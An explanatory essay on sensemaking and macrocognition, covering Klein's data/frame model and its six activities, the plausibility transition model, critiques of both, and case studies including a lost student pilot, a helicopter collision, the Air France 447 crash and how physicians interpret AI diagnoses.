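# Sensemaking as a macrocognitive process, and how people understand automated decisions

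## What sensemaking and macrocognition mean

Sensemaking is the continuing effort to explain a situation well enough to anticipate what comes next and act. Researchers who study skilled work count it as a form of macrocognition, their word for thinking as it occurs on the job, which also includes noticing problems, planning and coordinating with colleagues. They have mostly studied firefighters, nurses, pilots and military officers, who often have to act before they have all the facts. How people make sense of a situation now also matters for anyone who has to understand, or answer for, a decision that a computer made or proposed.

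Gary Klein, Brian Moon and Robert Hoffman give an everyday example in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 1* (2006). A man is alarmed by a list of his father's heart symptoms until a physician links them in one causal story. The father's condition has not changed, but the son can now explain the symptoms and has some idea of what to expect.

Klein, Moon and Hoffman define sensemaking as "a motivated, continuous effort to understand connections" among people, places or events in order to see where things are heading and act effectively. This is narrower than the everyday phrase "making sense of something". Comprehension is not enough, since a son could comprehend each fact about his father's condition and still not know what was wrong with him. Curiosity may start someone looking, but a curious person can be content with a fact that has no bearing on what to do next.

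Sensemaking also differs from having a mental model, which is a person's internal account of how something works, used to explain and predict it. A cardiologist has a mental model of the heart before seeing a patient, and uses sensemaking to find out whether the patient fits it. Situation awareness, what a person knows at a given moment about a situation and its likely future, is also a state rather than an effort. In practice, mental models and sensemaking are hard to separate. Barber, Crick and colleagues (2023), in *Gastroscopy for dyspepsia*, interviewed eight family physicians and four gastroenterologists about indigestion patients whom they had sent for, or given, a camera examination of the stomach that guidelines discourage. Both groups had detailed mental models of the complaint, and those models relied heavily on sensemaking. The problem was gaps in the information that passed between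 family physician and specialist.

The word "continuous" in the 2006 definition is open to dispute. Hutton (2019), in *Macrocognitive Models of Expertise*, describes sensemaking as a deliberate effort that surprise typically triggers and that stops once the explanation and the data agree. Probably the simplest way to reconcile the two is to say that the need for sensemaking lasts as long as the situation does, but the deliberate effort is intermittent.

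### Macrocognition and its functions

Macrocognition is a looser term. Holtrop, Potworowski and colleagues (2015), in *Understanding effective care management implementation in primary care*, use it for the study of thinking in complex, real-world tasks. Hutton uses it for the thinking itself, as it adapts to the complexities of work. Some researchers who study teams use it only for cognition that several people share. Hutton's sense is the most convenient because it covers both individuals and groups and lets us treat sensemaking as part of macrocognition.

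The prefix "macro" marks a contrast with microcognition, the components of thinking that psychologists isolate in the laboratory, such as working memory. Pietro Cacciabue and Erik Hollnagel usually get credit for the term because of their 1995 chapter on simulating cognition. In the passage that Hutton quotes, they describe the study of cognition in realistic tasks and say that it "only rarely" concerns events wholly inside the mind. By some reports, European cognitive systems engineers were already using the word in the 1980s. In an unpublished 1981 manuscript, Hollnagel had asked for a "macro-theory" of remembering to replace the many small theories of memory, though he did not use the word macrocognition.

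Klein, Ross, Hollnagel and colleagues turned the word into a research programme with their 2003 article, *Macrocognition*. They argued that people who design complex systems on a mistaken view of cognition can make performance worse, so designers need a description of the thinking that the work requires. Klein and colleagues drew that description as a wheel of functions, which are the things people achieve by thinking, and processes, which are the ways they think to achieve them.

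Researchers have never quite agreed on which functions belong on the wheel. A list from 2000 by Devorah Klein, Helen Klein and Gary Klein included situation awareness but not sensemaking. Patterson and Hoffman (2012), in *Visualization framework of macrocognition functions*, listed five functions, which they illustrated with a space shuttle mission: detecting problems, sensemaking, replanning, deciding and coordinating. Klein, Hoffman and Militello (2016), in *Naturalistic Decision Making + Macrocognition*, kept most of these and added managing uncertainty and risk, managing attention, and maintaining common ground, which is the shared understanding that lets people work together. *Healthcare information systems* instead classes managing attention as a *micro*cognitive process, on the grounds that "macro" should apply only to what relates directly to the goals of the work. It is therefore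 safer to treat these lists as working checklists than as findings about how the mind is divided.

In 2003, Klein, Ross and colleagues described macrocognition and microcognition as complementary levels of description, without claiming that macrocognition is a separate kind of cognition. They illustrated the relationship with their own finding that experienced people often recognise a situation as typical, think of one course of action and check it by imagining how it would play out. They conceded that this pattern is basically a combination of three mental shortcuts that laboratory psychologists already knew well. But decades of laboratory work on those shortcuts had not led anyone to the pattern. This is a good argument for studying people at work, but a weaker one for a distinct level of mind. In a critical paper that Ward, Hoffman and colleagues (2018) included in their research collection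 *Macrocognition*, Eric Laurent and Renzo Bianchi questioned whether the distinction should stand and argued for a single model that spans several scales.

There is some evidence that the processes on the checklist matter. Holtrop and colleagues followed five primary care practices in Michigan as each took on a care manager, a staff member who helps patients manage a chronic illness. They used 74 interviews to score how well and how often each practice made sense of the change, planned, decided, monitored, coordinated and handled the unexpected. The practices that scored higher introduced the new role more successfully. But five practices is a very small sample, and the researchers who scored these processes also scored one component of success. The practices differed in measures such as how many patients the care manager reached, but hardly at all in how much their patients' health improved.

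### Naturalistic decision making and its methods

Most people who study macrocognition belong to a research tradition called naturalistic decision making, which examines how experienced people think and decide in real settings. Klein, Hoffman and Militello describe naturalistic decision making as the community that studies macrocognitive processes.

Klein and Wright (2016), in *Macrocognition: From Theory to Toolbox*, trace the tradition to a 1989 workshop of about thirty researchers. It grew out of a programme that Judith Orasanu ran at the US Army Research Institute. The Navy sent representatives and was particularly interested because, a year earlier, the crew of the cruiser *Vincennes*, which had an advanced combat system, had mistaken an Iranian airliner for an attacking fighter and shot it down. Decision researchers at the time mostly gave college students unfamiliar tasks so that prior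 experience would not affect the results. But understanding the *Vincennes* incident required studying experience, time pressure and vague or conflicting goals.

Researchers in this tradition read manuals, watch people work, ask them to think aloud, and interview them about hard cases. The best-known interview method is the critical decision method. Klein, Roberta Calderwood and Anne Clinton-Cirocco developed it in 1988 in a project with fire ground commanders, the officers who direct crews at a fire, according to *Critical Decision Method*, a page on Klein's website. *Critical decision method for eliciting knowledge* (Klein, Calderwood and MacGregor, 1989) presents it as a variant of the critical incident technique that J. C. Flanagan published in 1954. To draw out expertise, the method adds questions about what a person could tell apart by looking, what made a case seem typical, and which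 cues were critical.

*Decision-making for Parents of Children With Medical Complexities* describes an interview in five steps. The interviewer and participant first choose an incident, usually a difficult one, and the participant tells the story without interruption. The interviewer then builds a timeline from the story, and together they mark the points at which the participant made a decision. Finally, the interviewer goes back over each point with the probing questions, because people telling a story for the first time tend to leave out the judgment that led from event to action. Researchers can also adapt the method to other purposes. Barber and colleagues asked about routine cases rather than unusual ones, and encouraged the physicians to consult their records while they talked.

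The critical decision method depends on experts' recollections, but Holtrop and colleagues observe that expert knowledge is often invisible to onlookers and hard for experts to reach by introspection. Asking about one real event helps, since a person can recall a cue without having a theory of why it mattered, but hindsight can still make the event seem more orderly than it was. Such interviews seem well suited to finding out what experienced people attend to, but not to showing how often they do it or what difference it makes.

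Laboratory researchers have pressed this point hard. After Raanan Lipshitz and colleagues made the case for naturalistic decision making in a 2001 journal article, sixteen commentaries followed, and their common theme was that the field needed more rigorous and controlled methods. Klein and Wright reply that researchers who took this advice would no longer be doing naturalistic research. They also grant that researchers in the field care less about testing hypotheses than about formulating useful models. Hutton reports that researchers built the field's main model of sensemaking largely from interviews of this kind and have done only limited validation of it since.

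### Four uses of one word

"Sensemaking" has at least four distinct uses in research, and they have different subjects as well as different authors.

Brenda Dervin introduced sensemaking, often written "sense-making", to information science in the 1980s as a method for studying how people seek information. In Dervin's account, a person trying to make sense of something runs into a gap, and the researcher asks what the gap was and how the person tried to bridge it.

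Karl Weick wrote about sensemaking in organisations in the 1990s and described seven properties of it. Hutton notes that others have mostly used Weick's theory to explain past disasters, such as the Mann Gulch forest fire.

Daniel Russell, Mark Stefik, Peter Pirolli and Stuart Card, at the research centre PARC, brought the word "sensemaking" into computing in 1993 with a paper on its "cost structure". They described a person who has to answer a question using a large body of information. The person builds a representation of the information, such as an outline or a set of categories, and then fits the information into it. This work takes time and effort, so a designer would naturally ask which steps a computer could make quicker or easier. Pirolli and Card later described the work of intelligence analysts as two loops, one for foraging for information and one for sensemaking proper.

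Klein uses "sensemaking" to describe how a person, generally an experienced one, explains events while they are still unfolding. The person fits the data into a frame, which is the story, map, script or plan that explains them, and the frame in turn affects what the person counts as data. Peter Hayward Jones, quoted in *Schools of sense-making*, says Klein focuses on the individual's mental model as applied to an outside situation. According to *A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking*, naturalistic researchers have adopted this account more than any other, and this report uses "sensemaking" in Klein's sense from here on. Of the four accounts, it is the closest to the position of someone who must judge a particular automated decision and then do something about it.

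### A person facing an automated decision

Suppose an emergency physician is treating a child who is short of breath, and an AI system that has processed the chart and scans returns a diagnosis of heart failure. The physician must now explain both the child's condition and the system's diagnosis. If the diagnosis comes without an explanation, the physician is in a worse position than the son with his father's list, who at least had the symptoms to work from.

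Explainable AI refers to methods that give people reasons for an AI system's outputs, or an account of how the system works. One can think of it as an attempt to do what the father's physician did, which was to present an understanding for others to adopt. Barber and colleagues call this "sense giving" and count it as part of sensemaking. The comparison is limited, however, because the son could reasonably take the story on trust, while the emergency physician is there partly to notice when the story is wrong.

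Klein, Moon and Hoffman already doubted in 2006 that computers would help experts by fusing data (merging several sources into one picture) or by generating hypotheses for them. People often describe sensemaking as connecting the dots, and Hutton explains that what counts as a dot depends partly on the frame a person is using, and that an experienced person may see one where a novice sees noise. This is a problem for software that merges or filters data, because it fixes what counts as evidence before the expert has looked.

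Weather forecasting is a simple example. A satellite image shows the tops of clouds, while radar detects rain and snow. Combining them into a single map of where it is raining is convenient and usually harmless. But sometimes the satellite shows thick cloud where the radar detects nothing, perhaps because the cloud is dry or a mountain is blocking the radar beam. A forecaster who can see both sources has a reason to find out why they differ, but the combined map hides the discrepancy.

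A ready-made hypothesis can have much the same effect. AI systems now produce far better diagnoses than anything available in 2006, which weakens the doubt insofar as it rested on the quality of the machine's suggestions. But the physician still has to recognise when the suggestion is wrong for a particular child. The clues are in the child's breathing, scan and history, and a confidently worded answer makes it easier to skip them.

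## How people build and revise an explanation

The data/frame model is Gary Klein's account of how people explain events and revise their explanations as more information comes in. *Data-Frame Theory*, a short page on his website, describes sensemaking as "fitting data into a frame and fitting a frame around the data". The data might be the colour of an infant's skin and the reading on a heart monitor, and the frame is the explanation that connects them. People do both kinds of fitting at once, so an emergency physician who has just read an AI system's diagnosis of heart failure will probably examine the infant with heart failure in mind.

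The word "frame" comes from Marvin Minsky, who proposed it in the 1970s in *A Framework for Representing Knowledge*. Minsky's frame is a remembered structure for a stereotyped situation, such as a child's birthday party, which a person recalls and adjusts to fit the occasion. Pontis and Blandford (2015), in *Understanding “Influence”*, note that in Minsky's account the situation determines which frame a person selects, while in Klein's the frame also determines which parts of the situation the person notices.

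### From a few facts to a first frame

People receive far more signals than they can use. How they interpret those signals depends on what they already know and what they are trying to do. In the incidents on which the model is based, the person always had a goal, such as keeping infants healthy or putting out a fire.

The fullest statement of the model is a 2007 chapter by Klein, Jennifer Phillips, Erica Rall and Deborah Peluso. Commoncog's *How Experts Sensemake* retells one of its examples, in which two Army helicopters collided during a night exercise. Captain B., who was on the battalion staff, at first knew little except that it had been dark, and he suspected night-vision goggles had caused one pilot to drift into the other helicopter. When he heard that the weather had been bad, he blamed the clouds. Then he learned that the helicopters had been flying below the clouds and that the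 rear one was carrying a load in a sling, so he thought the weight had stopped it from slowing down in time.

That story puzzled him, because the least agile aircraft should have been in front. He eventually learned that the wind had shifted and the crews had switched to an approach they had not rehearsed. The new approach ended in a U-turn and put the helicopter with the sling load at the back. The lead helicopter came in fast and turned, the next two broke away, and the one with the sling load kept going and hit the leader.

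Captain B. built each of his explanations from very few facts. Klein and his co-authors call such facts anchors. They say that one or two are often enough to call up a frame, and that three or four is the maximum. The frame then affects what the person looks for. If Captain B. had been explaining events by the weather, the order in which the helicopters flew would have been irrelevant. Once he was thinking about the sling load, it became the main thing he had to explain.

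A frame also gives the person expectations about what should happen next, and often an action to take. Phillips and Battaglia (2003), in *Instructional Methods for Training Sensemaking Skills*, describe a naval commander who could not tell whether an approaching aircraft was hostile. The commander locked the ship's weapon sights on it, and the pilot turned and flew away. The commander concluded that the aircraft was hostile but no threat for the moment. Phillips and Battaglia use the term "shaking the tree" for acting partly to produce data that would not otherwise exist.

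### In what sense people construct data

Klein and his co-authors say that people construct data as well as explanations. They mean that a signal becomes a datum only when someone treats it as relevant, not that people make up the facts.

Phillips and Battaglia show this with a student pilot, Joe, on a solo flight south across Ohio. His directional gyroscope was off by about 20 degrees, so he was drifting east while his instruments showed him on course. The first town looked larger than it did on his map, and he supposed that it had grown. The runway at the first airport was 20 or 30 degrees off from its expected direction, which did not bother him either. Later he noticed that trees covered the ground below. Trees are little help in locating a plane unless the pilot knows, as Joe did, that farmers have cleared the flat land in Ohio. His map showed flat ground along his whole route and higher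 ground to the east, so to him the trees were evidence that he had drifted.

Phillips and Battaglia argue against a pipeline view of understanding, in which data arrive first and a person processes them step by step into knowledge. In their own view, the frame determines what counts as data, which makes it hard to see how data could ever overturn the frame. This can happen because a frame also creates expectations, which observations can contradict. The more exact the expectations, the more easily this happens. A town can be somewhat larger than its symbol on a map suggests without anyone worrying. The Ohio River's bends and the smokestacks on its banks were too distinctive for Joe to explain away, and when he reached the river he found that he was 30 to 40 miles too far east.

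### The six activities

Phillips and Battaglia divide what people do with a frame into six activities. These activities can occur in different orders, and many episodes of sensemaking involve only one or two.

People *elaborate* a frame when it seems right but has gaps. They look for more data, infer what they cannot see, and add both to the frame. Joe was elaborating when he ticked off each town as a waypoint on his planned route. But people can elaborate a wrong frame in the same way. Each town Joe accepted as a match gave him another reason to think he was on course, although they were not the towns on his route.

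*Questioning* begins when something violates an expectation. The person does not yet know whether the frame is wrong, the situation has changed or the information is faulty. Joe began questioning his frame about 30 minutes into the flight, over a runway more than 45 degrees off the expected heading. People can question a frame too late, as he did, because each earlier mismatch was small enough to ignore. They can presumably also question it too readily and abandon a good explanation because of one bad reading.

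After questioning a frame, a person may keep it, usually by discounting the data that don't fit or explaining them away. This is called *preserving*. Joe checked his instruments, which seemed to be working, and flew on. Preserving can be reasonable, despite its bad reputation, because maps go out of date and sensors fail, and someone who never explained anything away would have to keep starting again. It becomes fixation when the person keeps explaining away data that should have led them to abandon the frame.

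*Comparing* frames becomes necessary when the same data fit more than one explanation. In another example from the chapter, also retold by Commoncog, a nurse in a neonatal intensive care unit knew a premature baby who had been doing well. At 2:30 the baby was limp and hardly responded to her mother, but the monitors were normal. By 3:50 her colour was changing, and at about 4:00 the nurse found undigested food in her stomach, which might only have meant that the feeding had not settled while her mother was holding her. Each sign had a harmless explanation, but together they fitted an infection better, and laboratory tests later confirmed one. Comparing takes time, and the infection was advancing while the nurse compared. It also requires a second frame, which an inexperienced person may not have. Pontis and Blandford note that the chapter gives three as the most frames a person can work with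 at once but offers no reason for that limit.

When the old frame has failed and no replacement is ready, the person has to *seek* a new one by deliberately looking for new anchors. Joe did this at the river, when he knew he was lost but didn't yet know where he was. Without a frame to indicate what is relevant, a person can easily search aimlessly or settle too soon on the first story that fits.

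In *reframing*, a person adopts a different explanation and uses it to reinterpret the earlier data, sometimes bringing back facts that he or she had dismissed. The misaligned runways that Joe had shrugged off now made sense, since they belonged to other airports. He used the river to work out his position and planned a new route. A new frame can still be wrong, as it was when Captain B. switched his explanation from the goggles to the weather.

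### Fragments of causal knowledge

Joe's reasoning about the trees is also an example of what Phillips and Battaglia call a fragmentary mental model. He combined a map with one rule of thumb, that flat land in Ohio is farmland, and had no complete account of how land, farming and vegetation are related there. In most of the incidents Phillips and Battaglia studied, people had no comprehensive mental model and worked with "bits and pieces of causal connections, rules of thumb, and principles", sometimes borrowed from another field as an analogy. On this view, people assemble a frame from such fragments as they need it.

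This helps explain how people can make some sense of a situation nobody has met before. It also explains how an account can be wrong as a whole even when each part of it is sound. Captain B. was right that a sling load makes it harder for a helicopter to stop, but he did not yet know why the helicopter was at the back.

Phillips and Battaglia's best evidence for fragments is a training study with ten Marine second lieutenants. The lieutenants played a platoon leader in simulated ambushes while an expert mentor questioned their reasoning. Each scenario contained a different trap, such as an enemy force larger than expected or an attack from the flank. In a pilot study, they did not get better at anticipating the next trap, even though the terrain, the mission and the people involved stayed the same. They should have improved if practice had given them a general skill at making sense of ambushes.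 The researchers then wrote new test scenarios that repeated some of the traps on different terrain. The lieutenants did significantly better on a test scenario if they had trained on the matching trap.

The ten beginners learned something quite specific. This counts against the idea that a few hours of practice build a general sensemaking skill, at least in this group. It is weaker support for the claim that people *never* consult a complete mental model, because beginners would have only fragments of one whichever theory is right. A better test would use people who have had years to connect those fragments.

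The relation between frames and mental models is also unsettled. Phillips and Battaglia describe frames as built from fragments of mental models. According to Matuschak's reading notes, the 2007 chapter by Klein et al. treats a mental model as one kind of frame, alongside stories, maps and scripts. Both may be true if small frames can be part of larger ones, but then it is unclear where one frame ends and the next begins.

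### The school bus in Kosovo

An explanation can depend heavily on one fragment, as a case from Kosovo shows. A school bus carried 60 to 80 students a day under armed escort, but the number fell to 10 as the escorts withdrew. The students' mothers decided whether they would ride, but planners had assumed the students decided for themselves. The case can illustrate all six activities, although matching the case to them does not establish what the planners thought.

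The withdrawal of the escorts and the fall in riders are enough to anchor a first frame, in which the students no longer feel safe and choose to stay off the bus. Planners could elaborate this frame by finding out which students had stopped riding and what frightened them, and might then write a message to reassure those students. Everything the planners learned could be accurate without showing them that the frame was wrong.

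If the students said they were happy to ride but the count stayed at 10, planners would have reason to question the frame. They could reasonably preserve it for a while by supposing that the students were hiding their fear, or that the message needed another week to work. They could also compare two frames, "the students will not ride" and "someone will not let them". A student who feels safe would get on the bus if the first were true, but stay at home if the second were. A planner who had not thought of the second frame would have to look for it, perhaps by asking families how they decide.

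Reframing makes the mothers the focus of the explanation. The 10 remaining riders then indicate how many students still have permission to travel, and a reassurance campaign should address the mothers, not the students.

The case also shows that parts of the model are unresolved. Commoncog reports from the 2007 chapter that people find it hard to reuse an anchor from one frame in another, which would help explain why they get stuck. But both explanations of the empty bus have the same anchors and differ only in who makes the decision. Captain B.'s sling load likewise anchored both his third explanation and his final one. If these changes count as elaboration because they repaired an existing frame, then the difference between elaborating and reframing depends on how large a change must be to count as reframing.

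*A Resources Model for Distributed Sensemaking* argues that the term "frame" conflates generic beliefs, which apply to many situations, with specific beliefs about the present one. The planners' generic belief was that students decide for themselves whether to take a bus. Their specific belief was that these particular students had decided against it. Separating the two helps locate the error in the generic belief, which no amount of information about these students' fears would have corrected. The paper also argues that the data/frame model barely addresses values. This omission matters here because a mother and a student may agree about the danger but disagree about whether school is worth it.

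### How the model changed

Klein's group started in 2001 with a scheme called FOCUS, then described sensemaking in terms of four facets before arriving at the six activities. The researchers had expected experts to reason in more complex ways than novices, and they catalogued about fourteen types of causal inference while investigating this. They found that experts used the same strategies as everyone else but built richer stories with them, which probably helps explain why the model is about frames and includes so little about kinds of inference.

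By 2003, Phillips and Battaglia had presented the six activities as a general model. They drew on Army information operations officers and Marine lieutenants, and on incidents involving nurses, naval officers, fireground commanders and Army captains. Klein's website dates the theory to 2006, when he published it with Moon and Hoffman. The long chapter followed in 2007.

The number of parts is unclear even in the chapter itself. Burns (2014), in *Integrated Cognitive-neuroscience Architectures for Understanding Sensemaking (ICArUS)*, quotes a list of eight from the chapter's opening pages. Pontis and Blandford find seven activities later in the chapter, the familiar six plus the initial step of connecting data with a frame. Commoncog describes four cycles.

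The list that Burns quotes has "fixation on the initial account" where Phillips and Battaglia had preserving the frame. This changes the meaning, because fixation is an error by definition, whereas preserving a frame may be right or wrong. Someone watching Joe fly on past the second runway could have said that he was preserving his frame, but would have needed to know where Joe was to call it fixation.

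### Whether the model rules anything out

Klein, Moon and Hoffman (2006) say in *Making Sense of Sensemaking 2* that their theory provides "nonobvious, testable hypotheses". They think the evidence departs from common belief on five subjects: causal reasoning, commitment to hypotheses, feedback and learning, confirmation bias, and whether sensemaking is a skill. Departing from common belief makes a hypothesis nonobvious, but it may still be hard to test.

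As a set of activities, the model rules out very little. A person who meets contrary data may question the frame, preserve it, compare it with another or drop it, and the model includes all of these responses without predicting which will occur. The responses can also be hard to tell apart. Phillips and Battaglia say that Joe did not compare frames, yet before he reached the river, when his instruments showed him on course, he was already wondering whether he had drifted east. Researchers who coded the spoken reasoning of Army officers could separate elaborating, questioning and comparing, but the data did not support finer distinctions.

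Pontis and Blandford tested the model on a new kind of problem. They asked eleven researchers in human–computer interaction to name the leaders and rising stars of their own field and of chemistry, thinking aloud as they searched. In all 44 tasks the participants used a single frame, their idea of what makes someone influential, and nobody replaced it. They also had to form that idea before they could search productively, whereas the 2007 chapter says that neither data nor frame comes first.

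Pontis and Blandford responded to these results by extending the model rather than counting the results against it. They added cycles for analysis and decision-making and a place for "frame instantiations", which here meant candidates' names. This is defensible, since Klein's group had developed the model for unfolding events, not for drawing up a list of eminent chemists. But it is hard to say what result would have led them to reject the model.

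Burns makes a more basic complaint, that the chapter never specifies data, frames and accounts precisely enough for anyone to measure them. He was designing experiments for a US intelligence programme that needed numerical scores, and he rebuilt sensemaking on Bayes' rule. For two competing hypotheses, H1 and H2, and a piece of evidence e, the rule is:

P(H1|e) / P(H2|e) = [P(H1) / P(H2)] × [P(e|H1) / P(e|H2)]

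The left side is how many times more probable H1 is than H2 given the evidence. It equals how many times more probable H1 was before the evidence, multiplied by how many times better H1 predicts the evidence. The likelihood, P(e|H), is the probability of the evidence if a hypothesis is true. Burns thinks that likelihoods are central to sensemaking and that the data/frame model leaves them out.

He applies this to a case from the 2007 chapter. Soon after the attacks of September 11, an intelligence analyst saw a rise in reports of small planes flying low near nuclear plants, which looked like terrorist surveillance. Then he read an Al Qaeda manual that told members to avoid attention, so terrorists seemed less likely to fly so openly. The analyst was a pilot, and he knew that instructors told lost students to look for nuclear plants as landmarks, which suggested that the pilots might be students.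 In the three areas with the most reports, the plants lay on lines between airports. The authorities had also detained 10 to 15 per cent of the pilots and found no ill intent.

Burns finds three kinds of reframing in this story: adding a hypothesis, revising a likelihood, and updating the probabilities by the rule. Only the first clearly replaces one explanation with another. Yet his experiments could test only the last, because he had to give participants the hypotheses, the likelihoods and usually the evidence. The programme's computer models had no expert knowledge, so he could not let participants use theirs. The result was measurable, but it left out most of what Klein's group wanted to explain, namely where hypotheses come from and why one person sees evidence where another sees nothing.

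The narrower claims that come with the model are easier to test than the model itself. Evidence against them would include people who routinely build a first explanation from eight or nine anchors, or a training course that improves sensemaking in fields it never covered. A reader's comment on Commoncog points out another claim that the 2007 chapter offers as falsifiable, that experts in natural settings do not succeed by keeping an open mind or delaying a first view. This contradicts much of the standard advice about bias. But the nurse who suspected an infection while still allowing that the baby might be well could be called open-minded. A fair test would have to define in advance how many explanations a person must hold, and for how long, to count as open-minded.

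## What starts the search for an explanation, and why wrong explanations last

The six activities describe what people do with an explanation, but not when they start or stop looking for one. In *The plausibility transition model for sensemaking*, Klein, Jalaeian and colleagues (2023) propose that surprise usually starts the search, which ends when the person has a story that feels plausible enough. A plausibility judgment is a person's sense that events *could* have happened as a story says. A false story can still seem plausible, which is a large part of why wrong explanations last.

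### Building a story one step at a time

Psychologists disagree about what surprise is. Foster and Keane treat it as a person's estimate of how hard an event will be to explain. In one of their scenarios, Rebecca swims at the beach and then finds that her skin has turned red in one version and turquoise in another. On their account, turquoise skin is more surprising because it is harder to explain. Reisenzein and colleagues define surprise as a mismatch between what a person expected and what happened. The plausibility transition model works with either definition, since in both cases the person has met something their current explanation does not cover. Ignorance can also start the search, as when someone wants to know how the Go-playing program AlphaGo works.

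If surprise usually starts the search for an explanation, a wrong explanation can last because nothing surprising happens. Joe, the student pilot who drifted east over Ohio, kept finding towns roughly where he expected them. Similarly, a physician may not question an AI system's wrong diagnosis if it is the one she expected.

When an event surprises people, they draw on what Klein and colleagues call a causal repertoire, the kinds of cause they know of for events like it. They use it to build a chain of states that ends in the event. For each link, they imagine the earlier state and ask whether the causes they know of would lead to the next one. The operator of a petrochemical plant, for example, might imagine being a molecule of ethane at a certain temperature and ask how much pressure they would feel. If the step is easy to imagine, the person accepts it. If it isn't, the story has a gap,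 which the person feels as mental strain.

Klein and colleagues list four ways to reduce the strain. A person can gather more information, look for a reason to distrust the awkward data, make an assumption, or extend the story. Captain B., who was trying to explain the helicopter collision, could not see why the aircraft with the sling load was at the back, and he filled this gap by gathering more information. If he had instead assumed that somebody had muddled the order, he would probably have felt just as satisfied.

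### When the story feels good enough

In this model, people stop searching for an explanation when the gaps are small enough and the strain has eased. Klein and colleagues describe the feeling as pieces clicking into place. They argue that people need some such stopping rule because no explanation goes "all the way down", and a person could always ask one more question. They are responding to Rozenblit and Keil, who found that people tend to settle for a shallow understanding and overrate its depth. Their reply shows that people must stop somewhere, but it doesn't show that the feeling of plausibility stops them in the right place.

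This rule probably often leads people to stop too early. Steps in a story feel smoother to someone who knows little about causes, so that person sees fewer gaps. Assumptions also reduce strain just as well as facts do. Of the four ways of closing a gap, gathering information is the most likely to reveal that the story is wrong, but it is usually the slowest. The rule also doesn't require anyone to look for a second story before accepting the first. Captain B.'s first theory, about night-vision goggles, had no obvious gap until he heard about the weather.

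The evidence for the model is thin. Klein and his co-authors started with 73 accounts of people explaining things, a convenience sample from books, magazines, newspapers and social media. They kept the 23 that were more detailed and came from sources they considered more reliable. Klein alone read them. He imagined himself as the person trying to understand the event with the information available at the time, and then worked out a general model.

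This is hard to do without hindsight, because Klein and most of the writers knew how the cases ended. One of the 23 cases is a *New Yorker* article by Malcolm Gladwell about the Branch Davidians, a religious group in Waco, Texas, whose behaviour seems irrational at the beginning of the article and makes sense by the end. Gladwell is a professional storyteller, so his explanation would be expected to take the form of a story. Klein and colleagues call the work exploratory and suggest ways to test it. The most distinctive test predicts that people will stop working on a gap abruptly, when the states click into place, rather than gradually as the strain declines.

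### Air France 447

Klein and colleagues apply the model at length to only one case, Air France Flight 447, an Airbus A330 that crashed into the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people on board. The BEA, France's air accident investigation agency, gives a much fuller chronology in its *Final Report On the accident on 1st June 2009* (2012), which draws on the flight recorders.

The aeroplane was cruising at 35,000 feet. The captain had gone to rest, and the less experienced of the two co-pilots was flying. At 2:10:05 the autopilot switched off, followed by the automatic control of thrust. Ice crystals had probably blocked the probes that measure airspeed, and the speed on the left-hand display fell from about 275 knots to 60. The computers had detected that the speeds were inconsistent, but the crew received no message about this and saw only the consequences, one after another. The false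 speeds also made the altitude reading drop by about 330 feet, and the pilot flying may have pulled the nose up partly to get back to his cruising height.

A wing stalls when it meets the air at too steep an angle and loses lift, and the remedy is to lower the nose. Within about five seconds the pilot had raised the nose enough to set off a brief stall warning. "What is that?" his colleague asked. The colleague noticed that they had lost the airspeed readings, and read out that the flight controls had gone into a mode called alternate law. In normal law, the A330's computers prevent a stall even if the pilot holds the stick all the way back, but in alternate law the pilots get only a warning.

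The colleague saw that they were climbing and told the pilot flying to descend. He lowered the nose somewhat, but the aeroplane kept climbing and losing speed. At 2:10:51 the stall warning came on again and sounded continuously for 54 seconds. The pilot flying set full thrust and kept pulling the nose up. The aeroplane reached about 38,000 feet, stalled and began to fall.

The captain returned at about 2:11:42. Around then the measured speeds dropped below 60 knots. Below that speed, the system treats its readings of the wing's angle as invalid and turns the stall warning off. The designers made it work this way partly to prevent false alarms. So the warning stopped while the aeroplane was falling at about 10,000 feet a minute. About half a minute later the pilot flying lowered the nose, the readings became valid, and the warning started again. On at least two occasions he seems to have responded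 by pulling the nose back up, which stopped the warning.

By this stage the alarm sounded when the co-pilot took the right action and stopped when he took the wrong one. He acted and watched the response, as the naval commander had done by locking his weapon sights on an unknown aircraft, but this time the response was misleading. The aeroplane hit the sea at 2:14:28.

Klein and colleagues describe the end of the flight differently from the BEA. In their account, the more experienced co-pilot seems to have taken over and put the nose down. This brought the warning back, and the aeroplane stalled while the crew tried to work out why. According to the BEA, he took the controls only for a moment and moved the stick to the left. The pilot flying made the nose-down inputs, when the aeroplane had already been stalled for about a minute.

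The order of events affects how much blame the warning deserves. Klein and colleagues conclude that it helped to kill the people it was supposed to protect. But the continuous warning was correct for its first 54 seconds, and at the start of that period the crew could still have saved the aeroplane by descending. The BEA judged that it was doubtless already too late to recover when the warning became misleading. The reversed warning probably helps explain why the captain could not work out what was happening, but not why his co-pilots had ignored the earlier, correct warning.

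Klein and colleagues attribute this to the belief that the aeroplane could not stall, which they say manufacturers had led crews to hold. In their account, the pilot flying apparently did not know that this protection had gone. They note that they base this interpretation on conversations with the aviation researcher Nadine Sarter and on the French report, and that other writers blame poor training. The BEA lists the belief as only one possibility. Another is that the pilot thought he was flying too fast. He could have taken the noise and shaking for signs of high speed, and 51 seconds after the continuous warning began he said, "I have the impression we have speed". He then cut the thrust to idle and tried to extend the speedbrakes. But he had earlier set full thrust, which suits a stall and makes no sense if the aeroplane is already too fast.

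There were other reasons to doubt the warning. The flight director, a pair of bars on the display that show the pilot where to steer, had reappeared and was indicating that the nose should go up. A different alarm had sounded for 34 of the 46 seconds between the autopilot's disconnection and the continuous stall warning. The co-pilots had practised approaching a stall only at low altitude, in exercises where they knew the warning was coming. The BEA also found that on earlier flights that had lost their speed readings, almost all the crews who heard a stall warning thought it surprising and irrelevant. The explanation is therefore unlikely to be something peculiar to one pilot. The recorders preserved what he said and did, which is consistent with several different beliefs.

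The accident is a good example of surprise and of people discounting anomalies, but a poor example of stopping the search too early, because the crew never found an explanation that satisfied them. When the captain came in, the co-pilots told him they had lost control, and one said that he did not understand and that they had tried everything.

### Explaining contrary data away

A person choosing between two stories may have to explain away some of the data in either case. Klein and colleagues say the captain of the USS *Vincennes* faced this choice before his ship shot down the Iranian airliner. The aircraft could be an airliner or a fighter preparing to attack, and each story conflicted with some of his data. He found the data against the airliner story harder to explain away, so he rejected the airliner story.

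Strain of this kind resembles the likelihoods that Burns thinks sensemaking depends on, because both concern how well a story accounts for the data. Neither includes how common airliners are compared with attacking fighters, so a captain who compared the two stories only by strain would ignore that. If some of his data were wrong, he would also be comparing how well each story fitted the errors.

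The earlier crews who explained away brief stall warnings came to no harm. But explaining away can turn into fixation without the person noticing, because contrary data tend to arrive one piece at a time and each piece may have a plausible explanation. A person can accept ten such explanations without considering how unlikely it is that all ten are true.

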